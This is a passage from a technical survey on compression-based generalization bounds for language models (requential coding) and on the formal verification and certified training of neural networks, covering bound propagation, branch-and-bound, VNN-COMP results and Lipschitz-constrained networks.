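3. The encoder accepts one candidate, using a rule that makes the accepted batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
4. The encoder records only the number of the accepted candidate.
5. Both sides train their copies of the student on that batch, and the process repeats.

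Rejection sampling is the simplest rule for accepting a candidate. If the student generates a batch with probability P and the teacher would generate it with probability Q, the encoder accepts it with a probability proportional to Q/P. The chance that the student generates a batch and the encoder accepts it is then proportional to P × Q/P = Q, as required. If the two networks agree completely, the encoder can always accept the first candidate, and the message contains almost no information.

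With a more efficient rule, the average message length in bits is at most

KL(Q‖P) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q‖P)) + 5.21,

where KL(Q‖P) is the divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, measured in bits. Suppose that, for a choice between two tokens, the teacher's probabilities are 60% and 40% and the student's are 50% each. Sending a particular token would take one bit, but the divergence is only about 0.03 bits. The extra terms are negligible because each message covers a batch of more than 100,000 tokens.

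Decoding does not require the teacher, so the teacher's size and training add nothing to the code length. Information from the real data reaches the student only through the recorded choices, and the code length is approximately the sum of the divergences over all training steps, which is roughly the area between the student's and the teacher's loss curves. This area is small because the student's loss stays close to the teacher's. In prequential coding, by contrast, the code length includes the full loss on every token.

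Qiu and colleagues shortened the code further in two ways. They averaged the teacher's weights over recent training steps, so the student did not have to follow random fluctuations. They also periodically reset the teacher to a copy of the student and trained it on real data until it regained its previous loss. The resulting teacher is usually closer to the student than the previous one.

For models with 100 million parameters, requential coding used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding, and the complete code was shorter than 4 bits per parameter. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* also compared requential coding with the estimate from the loss curve. In its experiments, the estimate was typically several times too long, although the two methods ranked data sets similarly.

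### A code that nobody has to send

Producing the actual file would be impractical. A code of 1 bit per parameter, with 20 tokens per parameter, averages 0.05 bits per token, or about 26,000 bits for a batch of 524,288 tokens. The encoder would have to examine around 2^26,000 candidates to find the right one. Using blocks of 200 tokens would shorten the search, but the extra terms would more than double the length of the file, and encoding would still take nearly 700 times as much computation as training. Decoding takes only about as much computation as ordinary training.

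The bound requires a code that assigns the student a description of a certain length, but nobody has to produce the file, just as nobody has to train every network to which a PAC-Bayes prior assigns probability. Qiu and colleagues therefore sample each batch directly from the teacher, train the student on it and add up the divergences. The student's training has the same probability distribution as it would under the full encoding procedure.

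The length of a real file would vary randomly around its expected value. Qiu and colleagues prove a limit on this variation for an idealized encoder that can examine unlimited candidates. For a model with 100 million parameters, they estimate that the file would exceed the reported length by less than 1%, with 99% confidence. Strictly, the remaining 1% chance adds to the bound's failure probability δ.

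### Larger models with shorter codes

The evidence that larger models can have shorter codes comes from comparisons at fixed loss. Qiu and colleagues trained models on OpenWebText split into characters, greyscale CIFAR-5M images split into pixels, and FineWeb web text split into ordinary tokens. The models had 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on the first two data sets and up to 1 billion on FineWeb. For each data set, they recorded each model's code length when it reached the smallest model's final loss. This length shrank as the parameter count rose about a hundredfold, and for the largest models it was well below 1 bit per parameter.

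Larger models reach the same loss in fewer training steps, so they need fewer recorded choices and have a shorter code. If two models have the same loss on the same text, the one with the shorter code has the better bound. This might not hold if D counted only the tokens each model trained on, because the larger model would then have a smaller D.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison partly reflects computing power. The decoder for a larger model does more computation, and a small model might have a shorter description if a larger model helped to encode its training data. The results therefore show that large models have short descriptions, but they do not rule out equally short descriptions for small models with the same loss.

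Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, gave a similar result. Qiu and colleagues trained ensembles of one, two, four and eight networks on FineWeb, each with 77 million parameters. The members started from different random seeds but learned from the same teacher and the same sequence of batches, so a single code described the whole ensemble. Averaging cancelled some of the members' individual errors and kept the ensemble closer to the teacher. Larger ensembles needed fewer bits to reach the final loss of a single network, even though they had up to eight times as many parameters.

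### Bounds at fixed data and at 20 tokens per parameter

Qiu and colleagues put these code lengths into Finzi and colleagues' bound. For comparison, they also calculated the bound for an ordinarily trained model, assuming it could be rounded to 4 bits per parameter with no increase in loss.

On OpenWebText, with 2 billion training tokens for every model, the requential bound improved from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Uniform guessing among the 96 possible characters would give 4.56 nats. The bound based on 4-bit weights was competitive only for small models and rose steeply for large ones, because N/D increased.

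With 20 tokens per parameter, the requential bound was again better than the 4-bit bound and again improved with model size. On OpenWebText, the gap it certified fell to 0.26 nats per character at 247 million parameters. Code lengths were around 1 bit per parameter. On CIFAR-5M and FineWeb, excluding the smallest models, this number fell as a power of model size. C fell with it, so the bound became tighter as well as lower.

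Suppose V is 50,000, N/D is 1/20 and Σ is 0.3. The table shows the resulting penalty in nats per token, excluding any rounding gap. These figures illustrate the formula and are not measured results.

| Bits per parameter | C | C ln V | Σ√C | √(2C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.139 | 1.50 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

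Going from 4 bits per parameter to 1 divides C ln V by four and the total by about three. It also reduces smoothing from about 12% uniform guesses to about 3%, so the certified model is closer to the one people would use. Below about half a bit per parameter, √(2C) becomes the largest term, and dividing the code length by four then only roughly halves the penalty. Finzi and colleagues consider this term pessimistic and suggest that handling very large losses better might remove it.

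Training on more tokens per parameter also makes C smaller. At LLaMA-3 8B's roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, the total before adding the rounding gap would be about 0.08 nats even with 4 bits per parameter. But the rounding gap might then be the largest term, since the formula in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* predicts 0.4 nats at 4 bits for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. If Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues are right about the learning rate, a different training schedule could reduce the gap.

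Repeating data loosens the bound. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its code grew faster than the loss fell. The bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, which correctly predicted a gradual rise in overfitting. Some of the code's growth may be unnecessary, because the code also keeps information that the model has since forgotten.

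### What the bound leaves out

If bits per parameter keep falling as a power of model size, C and the certified gap both go to zero. This is an extrapolation from a power law that Qiu and colleagues fitted to the five largest models on each data set, with at most about a billion parameters, and no one has proved that the trend must continue. The loss-curve argument makes the trend plausible, but as Finzi and colleagues point out, it does not explain why loss falls as a power law.

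The guarantee covers only the smoothed student, so a developer has to train one and then either use it or bound how much it differs from the original. If the teacher's checkpoints already exist, training the student takes about a third more computation than an ordinary training run of the same size.

Like the earlier token-level bounds, the requential bound covers new next tokens in contexts from the training data, not new contexts. A held-out test avoids these restrictions and gives a tighter result, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conceded about their own certificate. The requential bound is valuable because it shows that the training data alone can account for much of a large model's ability to generalize.

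Even a perfectly tight bound on this loss would reveal little about rare or harmful behaviour. Suppose a model makes the worst possible prediction on one token in a million. At 1 bit per parameter, smoothing limits the loss on that token to about 14 nats, so these failures add only 0.000014 nats to the average. The certified gap of 0.26 nats is more than 10,000 times larger. The loss also measures how well a model predicts existing text, while users depend on the text it writes. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a bound on the quality of that generated text might be more relevant.

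## Formal verification by bound propagation and search

A bound on average loss cannot rule out rare failures. Formal verification tries to rule them out by proving that a network has a stated property for every input in a region. The region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the proof has to rely on the network's weights instead of examples. The proof requires no assumption about how often each input occurs, and its conclusion is certain.

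The standard property is local robustness within a distance ε of an image that the classifier labels correctly. Researchers usually define the distance as the largest change in any one pixel, so the region is a box in which each pixel can vary independently by up to ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps.

A verifier can prove local robustness by showing that the correct label's score stays above every other label's score throughout the box. To do this, it computes a lower bound on the correct label's score minus each other label's score. If all of these bounds are above zero, the proof is complete.

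A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

### Why exact verification is hard

If each ReLU is known to be on or off, the rest of the network's arithmetic is linear, and a computer can check the property quickly. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of states.

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but an algorithm that could always find one quickly could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly, and nobody knows such an algorithm. The proof converts 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In the network, each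 variable has its own neurons, and other neurons compute whether the conditions hold. The network can reach a target output only if some assignment satisfies all the conditions.

This proof uses wider networks for more variables, so it left open whether narrow networks are easier to verify. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that the problem is still NP-complete with only four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. Their construction encodes all the variables in the base-4 digits of that input, using 1 for true and 3 for false, and successive layers read the digits one at a time. Using only these two digits leaves gaps between valid inputs, where the network's output can change gradually, since it is continuous and cannot jump between values. A part of the network two neurons wide detects inputs that are not close to a valid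 string of digits.

If the inputs are limited to valid strings, verification is NP-complete even with three neurons per layer. Networks with one neuron per layer are easy to verify, but the complexity for widths two and three is still unknown when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. Limiting width therefore does not make verification easy when depth is unlimited.

These results describe the worst case. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network that encodes a hard logic puzzle, so verification can still succeed in practice if quick, approximate bounds are tight enough.

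### Interval propagation

The simplest form of bound propagation stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. A neuron's lower limit is the sum of its bias, each positive weight times the lower limit of its input, and each negative weight times the upper limit of its input. Swapping the two limits gives the neuron's upper limit. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. The whole calculation takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

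The limits are always valid, but they can be loose because they ignore relationships between neurons. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the output is z = y₁ + y₂. Each neuron ranges over [−2, 2], so interval propagation gives [−4, 4] for the output. But x₂ cancels, leaving z = 2x₁, so the true range is [−2, 2]. To reach 4, both neurons would have to equal 2 at once, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

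### How looseness grows with width and depth

In a large network, this lost cancellation compounds from layer to layer. The effect is easiest to calculate for a network with L layers of n neurons, no ReLUs, and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let every input vary by up to ε in either direction.

In interval propagation, the half-width of a neuron's interval is the sum, over its n inputs, of the size of the weight times the half-width of the input. The average size of a weight is σ√(2/π), so each layer multiplies the half-width by about nσ√(2/π). After L layers, it is about

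ε × (nσ√(2/π))^L.

To find the true range, note that the whole network is a single linear function of the input. Each of its coefficients is a sum of n^(L−1) terms, one for each route through the network, and each term is a product of L weights. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of a coefficient is only σ^L × n^((L−1)/2). Adding the average sizes of n such coefficients gives a true half-width of about

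ε × n√(2/π) × σ^L × n^((L−1)/2).

Dividing the first result by the second gives

interval width / true width ≈ (2n/π)^((L−1)/2).

Every layer after the first makes the intervals looser by a factor of √(2n/π), regardless of the size of the weights. This is because interval propagation adds n terms as if they all had the same sign, while n terms with random signs add up to only about √n times their typical size.

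| Layers | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 51 |
| 4 | 2,100 | 133,000 |
| 6 | 339,000 | 350 million |

The distance that interval propagation can certify shrinks by the same ratios. If the two-layer network with 256 neurons per layer is robust up to a distance ε, interval propagation can certify it only up to about ε/13. For a fixed number of layers, the parameter count N grows as n², so the looseness grows as N^((L−1)/4). With six layers, multiplying the parameter count by ten makes the intervals about 18 times looser.

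Trained networks do not have random weights, and a ReLU that is off throughout the box blocks all uncertainty. Networks can also be trained to reduce the looseness. The calculation therefore describes what happens when nothing counteracts the growth.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs, so it preserves the cancellation that intervals lose. In the two-neuron example, it gives z = 2x₁ and the correct range. For a network without ReLUs, it is exact at any width and depth.

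All the looseness then comes from ReLUs. If a neuron's input x lies between l and u, and both limits are positive or both are negative, the ReLU is always on or always off and is exactly linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

a × x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. For a range of [−1, 3], the upper line has a height of 0.75 at x = 0, where the ReLU's true output is 0.

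CROWN, a widely used method from 2018, applies these lines backwards from the output. To find a lower bound on the difference between two scores, it first writes the difference as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's weight is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. This produces a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier. Repeating the step back to the input gives a linear function of the pixels. Its minimum over the box is easy to find by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller.

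CROWN needs the limits l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines, so it runs a backward pass for each layer. For L layers of n neurons, this takes roughly L²n³ operations, compared with Ln² for intervals. If the number of layers is fixed, a network with ten times the parameters takes about ten times as many operations with intervals and about 32 times as many with CROWN.

A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slope a for each unstable neuron by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Since every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, a poor choice loosens the bound but cannot make it false.

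### The limit on treating neurons one at a time

Even with the best slopes, this kind of relaxation bounds each unstable neuron separately and so loses the dependence between neurons. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The true output is always zero. At x = 0, however, the relaxation allows each neuron to take any value from 0 to 0.5, regardless of the other's value. The first can then be 0.5 while the second is 0, so the upper bound on the output is 0.5.

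In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues showed that many existing verifiers solve approximate versions of the same optimization problem, which uses the tightest possible convex region for each neuron considered separately. They then solved the problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using more than 22 CPU-years of computation. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between the robustness that verifiers could prove and the robustness measured by attacks, so better algorithms for the same relaxation would not help much.

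One way past this barrier is to add constraints that involve several neurons. In the example, a constraint that the two neurons are equal would make the bound exact. But there are many possible groups of neurons, and calculating constraints for all of them takes a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) adds such constraints only for a small set of neurons where the ordinary relaxation seems to be loosest. On fully connected MNIST networks, the Marabou verifier solved 49% more problems with this method and took 17% less time.

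### Branch-and-bound

Another way to tighten the bounds is to split the problem into cases. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, branch-and-bound picks an unstable neuron and handles the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter. In the example with two identical neurons, a single split is enough, because the output is x − x = 0 when x is positive and 0 − 0 = 0 when it is negative.

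The verifier splits any unproved case and continues until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. This makes the method complete, but k unstable neurons can lead to as many as 2^k cases. Wider and deeper networks tend to have more unstable neurons and looser initial bounds, so the verifier may need more splits to finish a proof.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, builds each split into the backward pass by adding an adjustable number, β, that accounts for the extra condition. This avoids solving a separate linear program for each case and lets a GPU process thousands of cases at once. Another tool, NeuralSAT, records combinations of neuron states that cannot occur and skips any later case that contains one. For networks with only a few inputs, splitting the input box itself is often better.

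### What verifiers can prove

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. Each test instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect answer.

Networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 instances in the main track, and NeuralSAT came second with 2,437.

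*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the same tool won that year. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 main-track instances, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

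The organizers also entered a simple baseline that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation, without splitting into cases. It produced only 544 proofs. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because several benchmarks leave out instances that plain linear relaxation can prove.

The table shows how the winner did on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved |
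|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 minutes | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
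| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 100% |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is the largest network, but its 18 properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and changing one pixel makes few neurons unstable. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and much harder to verify. They contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the benchmark excludes instances that are easy to prove or to refute. For the traffic sign networks, which round their internal signals to +1 or −1, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties.

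How a network computes its function also affects how hard it is to verify. One benchmark consists of existing networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The winner still solved all 120 instances, while the baseline solved 43%.

### The effect of widening a network

Ladner and colleagues also report a more direct test of width, using six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to certify. The classifiers come in pairs that share the same seven-layer design but differ in width. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

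| Data set and distance | Width | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

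The wider network was more accurate in every pair. But on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2/255, its certified accuracy was almost six points lower, and verification timed out on more than twice as many images. Since any of those images might be robust, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be from 60.3% to 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is lower.

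At 8/255, widening the network did not increase timeouts, possibly because training for a larger distance leaves fewer unstable neurons. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy rose slightly despite the extra timeouts. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a wider network can be harder to verify even when training is designed to make verification easy.

### Splitting verification across GPUs

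Large networks can also exhaust a GPU's memory. The weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes, and linear relaxation needs other large matrices too. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods used to train large models to split the required memory between two GPUs.

In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of the weights and does part of the calculation. For a network with one such layer, this cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. But to avoid constant communication between the GPUs, the researchers used intervals instead of linear relaxation to find the limits of some hidden neurons. They then measured how far the final bounds moved from those of a single GPU, using networks with 256 neurons per layer:

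| Layers | Change in the bounds |
|---|---|
| 2 | less than 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
| 6 | 750 to 792 |

The bounds remained valid, but at six layers they were probably too loose to prove anything useful. For the MNIST networks from VNN-COMP, going from four layers to six multiplied the change by 140 for lower bounds and 188 for upper bounds. The formula for random linear networks predicts a factor of 163 for two extra layers of this width. The close match may be partly luck, since these networks contain ReLUs and intervals replaced only some of the linear bounds, but it suggests the formula estimates the growth reasonably well.

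The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage. Each GPU holds half of every weight matrix, collects the other half just before using it, and discards it afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as on one GPU, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. For wide networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

Once branch-and-bound begins, the main problem is storing the adjustable slopes, which the verifier keeps for every unstable neuron in every case it is processing. For one MNIST network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so splitting the weights saved nothing. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should split the slopes instead. They tested only two GPUs, and more hardware would not stop the number of cases from growing exponentially.

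### Proofs about the software that runs

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of a ReLU. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and a slightly larger input gives about 0.93749994.

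Such errors can add up over many layers, and Manino and colleagues say the errors are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs. One solution is to verify the program that runs the network. The same team tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, including complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the pieces and incorrect answers for 3%.

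Verifiers can also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. No other tool found a counterexample to any of them, but this does not show that the proofs are correct. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The organizers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

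### Deciding what to prove

To verify a network, someone must first state the desired property mathematically. This is easiest when the inputs and outputs are physical quantities. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks, for instance, take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and score each possible turn. Engineers can write down which scores are acceptable in which situations. Similarly, a network that helps control a power grid must keep voltages and power flows within known limits.

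Local robustness is a weaker specification. It requires the label to stay the same near a given image, but people want the label to be right for every image that shows the same thing. Nobody has a formula for that set of images. One VNN-COMP benchmark comes closer by checking whether a classifier still recognizes an object when the camera moves. The winning tool solved 99 of the 100 instances, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

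The difficulty is greater for language. Another benchmark covers two safety problems: recognizing when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and recognizing medical questions that a chatbot could answer harmfully. Its designers generated paraphrases of example sentences and used a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. For each example, they drew the smallest box that contained all its paraphrases. The property to verify is that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

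The winner proved this property for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples for the other 662. These results are exact, but they are only loosely connected to the safety question. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that might not correspond to any real sentence. A proof covers only paraphrases that fall inside the box, and it does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

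This gap is central to a dispute about whether formal verification could make advanced AI safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers provide high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

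Critics object that the properties people care about most, such as not harming or deceiving anyone, have no formal specification. Harm depends on context and on people's reactions, and a guarantee is only as good as the model that predicts those reactions. A system could satisfy its specification and still cause unforeseen harm. Some researchers hope to derive proofs about average performance from a network's internal structure. These proofs would not have to cover every input, but they would still need a mathematical measure of success.

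Supporters reply that a specification could rule out a limited set of disasters, or apply only in fields where engineers already write formal requirements, without capturing everything people value. An AI could also write a program or plan and prove that this output, rather than its own network, meets the specification. A simple checker could then confirm the proof however large the network was.

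That answer avoids the problem of bounds getting looser as networks get wider and deeper, and it is convincing for software with precise requirements. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because proving each conversation harmless would first require a definition of harm. Current verifiers are also far from being able to verify such a system directly, since the largest network in the VNN-COMP table, VGG-16, has only about as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

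## Training networks so that they can be certified

Verifiers usually work on a finished network, and their bounds get looser as networks get wider or deeper. Developers can instead train a network so that it is easy to certify. They can minimize a certified bound during training, or build the network from layers that cannot stretch distances, which caps its Lipschitz constant before training starts.

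### Training on the bound

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each training image. Robustness depends on the highest loss anywhere in the box around the image, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Adversarial training searches the box for an input with high loss and trains on it. The search may miss the worst input, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the highest loss. Networks trained this way often resist known attacks, but it is hard to prove anything about them with a verifier.

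Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss over a box of allowed inputs. It propagates the whole box through the network to bound the differences between output scores, then computes the loss from those bounds. Reducing this loss makes a proof more likely to succeed.

Interval propagation has worked better in training than more precise methods, even though its bounds are the loosest of the common methods. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) cite earlier evidence that precise bounds create harder optimization problems, then examine how training on intervals affects the weights.

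They define tightness as the half-width of the smallest box that contains all of the network's possible outputs, divided by the half-width of the box that interval propagation gives. A value of 1 means that the intervals are exact. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and inputs that vary by up to ε, the two half-widths are

smallest box: |W₂W₁| ε, and interval propagation: |W₂| |W₁| ε,

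where the bars replace every entry of a matrix by its absolute value. Only the first formula keeps the cancellation between routes with opposite signs. The results agree for every input box only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all the routes between them have the same sign.

This is a severe restriction. If such a network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, the signs in one row and one column of W₂W₁ determine the signs of all its other entries. Only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely (19 out of 100 when d is 10). Training on intervals pushes the weights towards this form, which limits the functions the network can represent and so reduces its accuracy.

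Mao and colleagues compared training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, with each pixel allowed to change by 2/255:

| Training method | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Intervals as a weak penalty | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| Intervals on a small part of the box | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Intervals on the whole box | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

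Tighter networks were less accurate, and at this distance they also had lower certified accuracy. A branch-and-bound verifier can make up for some looseness, so the accuracy lost by making the intervals nearly exact outweighs the benefit to verification. At 8/255, however, training on the whole box gave higher certified accuracy than the weak penalty (31.0% against 27.9%), though lower ordinary accuracy (42.2% against 51.4%). Its tightness was 0.977.

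### Width and depth under certified training

Before training, tightness falls with width and depth, as in the earlier calculation for random linear networks. Mao and colleagues give a tightness of 0.056 for two random linear layers with 500 neurons between them, and they show that ReLUs raise tightness by a factor of about √2. They measured the same decline in untrained versions of CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network popular in this field.

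Training on intervals can make up for the looser bounds of wider networks. Mao and colleagues trained versions of CNN7 with 0.5 to 16 times the standard width. Tightness gradually fell as width increased, but the wider networks fitted the data well enough that certified accuracy still rose with every increase, though by less each time. Among networks with 3 to 13 layers, however, certified accuracy peaked at 7 layers and then dropped.

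These accuracies come from the training images, so they show how well each network could fit the certified loss, not how well it would do on new images. The results on test images are weaker but mostly agree. Doubling or quadrupling the width of CNN7 raised certified accuracy by about 0.1 to 1.2 points in 10 of 11 comparisons across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other. Mao and colleagues point out that gains of this size match several years of progress in training methods.

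In Kaulen's tests, by contrast, widening a CIFAR-10 network lowered its certified accuracy at 2/255 by almost six percentage points. His networks had higher ordinary accuracy than those of Mao and colleagues, which suggests that his training did less to tighten the bounds. Looser bounds would leave more for branch-and-bound to resolve, and verification did time out more often on the wide network.

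A further theorem helps explain why a trained network benefits from width. Suppose the inputs have many dimensions but the data vary in only 100 independent directions. A layer of 100 neurons can store any data point, and the next layer can rebuild that point exactly. But if the directions are randomly oriented, interval propagation returns a box about 64 times as wide as the input box, and even the smallest box that contains every possible output is about 8 times as wide. A layer with as many neurons as inputs can copy each input, which leaves the box unchanged.

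### A certificate from the Lipschitz constant

Certifying a network with a known Lipschitz constant does not require bound propagation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how to certify a prediction by running such a network once.

Here the distance between two images is Euclidean: the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. Let the network's vector of scores have Lipschitz constant K. If an attacker changes the image by a distance r, the score vector moves by at most Kr. Suppose that the top score changes by a and the runner-up's by b. The gap between them then changes by a − b, which is at most √2 × √(a² + b²), and so at most √2 × Kr. The worst case is when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. The label cannot change while √2 × Kr is smaller than the original gap, so the certified radius is

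radius = (top score − second score) / (√2 × K).

The same argument covers every other label, because their scores are further below the top score. If K is 1 and the top two scores are 0.8 and 0.3, the radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35. A common test distance is 36/255, or about 0.14. An attacker could reach this distance by changing one pixel value by 36 brightness steps, or by changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 steps each. Other definitions of distance change only the factor of √2.

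### Keeping the constant at 1

The simplest bound on K is the product of the layers' spectral norms, the same product that grew quickly with depth in the norm-based generalization bounds. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm makes the product 1, but then only vectors in the direction that the matrix stretches most keep their full length. If the directions that carry useful information shrink by 10% in each layer, only about 3% of the gap between scores remains after 32 layers, while the formula still uses K = 1.

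Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, and then

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖²

for every vector x. The layer preserves all distances, so the product stays at 1 at any depth and no direction shrinks. ReLUs do not stretch distances either, although they can shrink them.

Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep the matrices orthogonal. Adding a penalty to the loss keeps them only approximately orthogonal, which weakens the guarantee. The network can instead compute an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters, but it must repeat this calculation at every training step. The optimizer can also move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

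A network with a Lipschitz constant K of 1 still needs a large gap between its scores to give useful certificates. If it isn't trained for that gap, its certified radii are valid but close to zero. Researchers therefore use a loss that stays high until the correct label leads by at least √2 times the target radius. The network cannot widen this lead by scaling up all its scores, because that would raise K by the same factor.

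### Early limits to scaling

For several years, adding parameters to these networks brought little benefit. In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Wang and Manchester (2023) compared their design with an earlier one, SLL. On Tiny-ImageNet, going from 167 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised SLL's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 19.5% to 23.0%, while Wang and Manchester's network reached 24.7% with only 39 million. Size still helped on CIFAR-100, where an SLL network with 236 million parameters reached 36.5% and their network, with 26 million, reached 35.3%.

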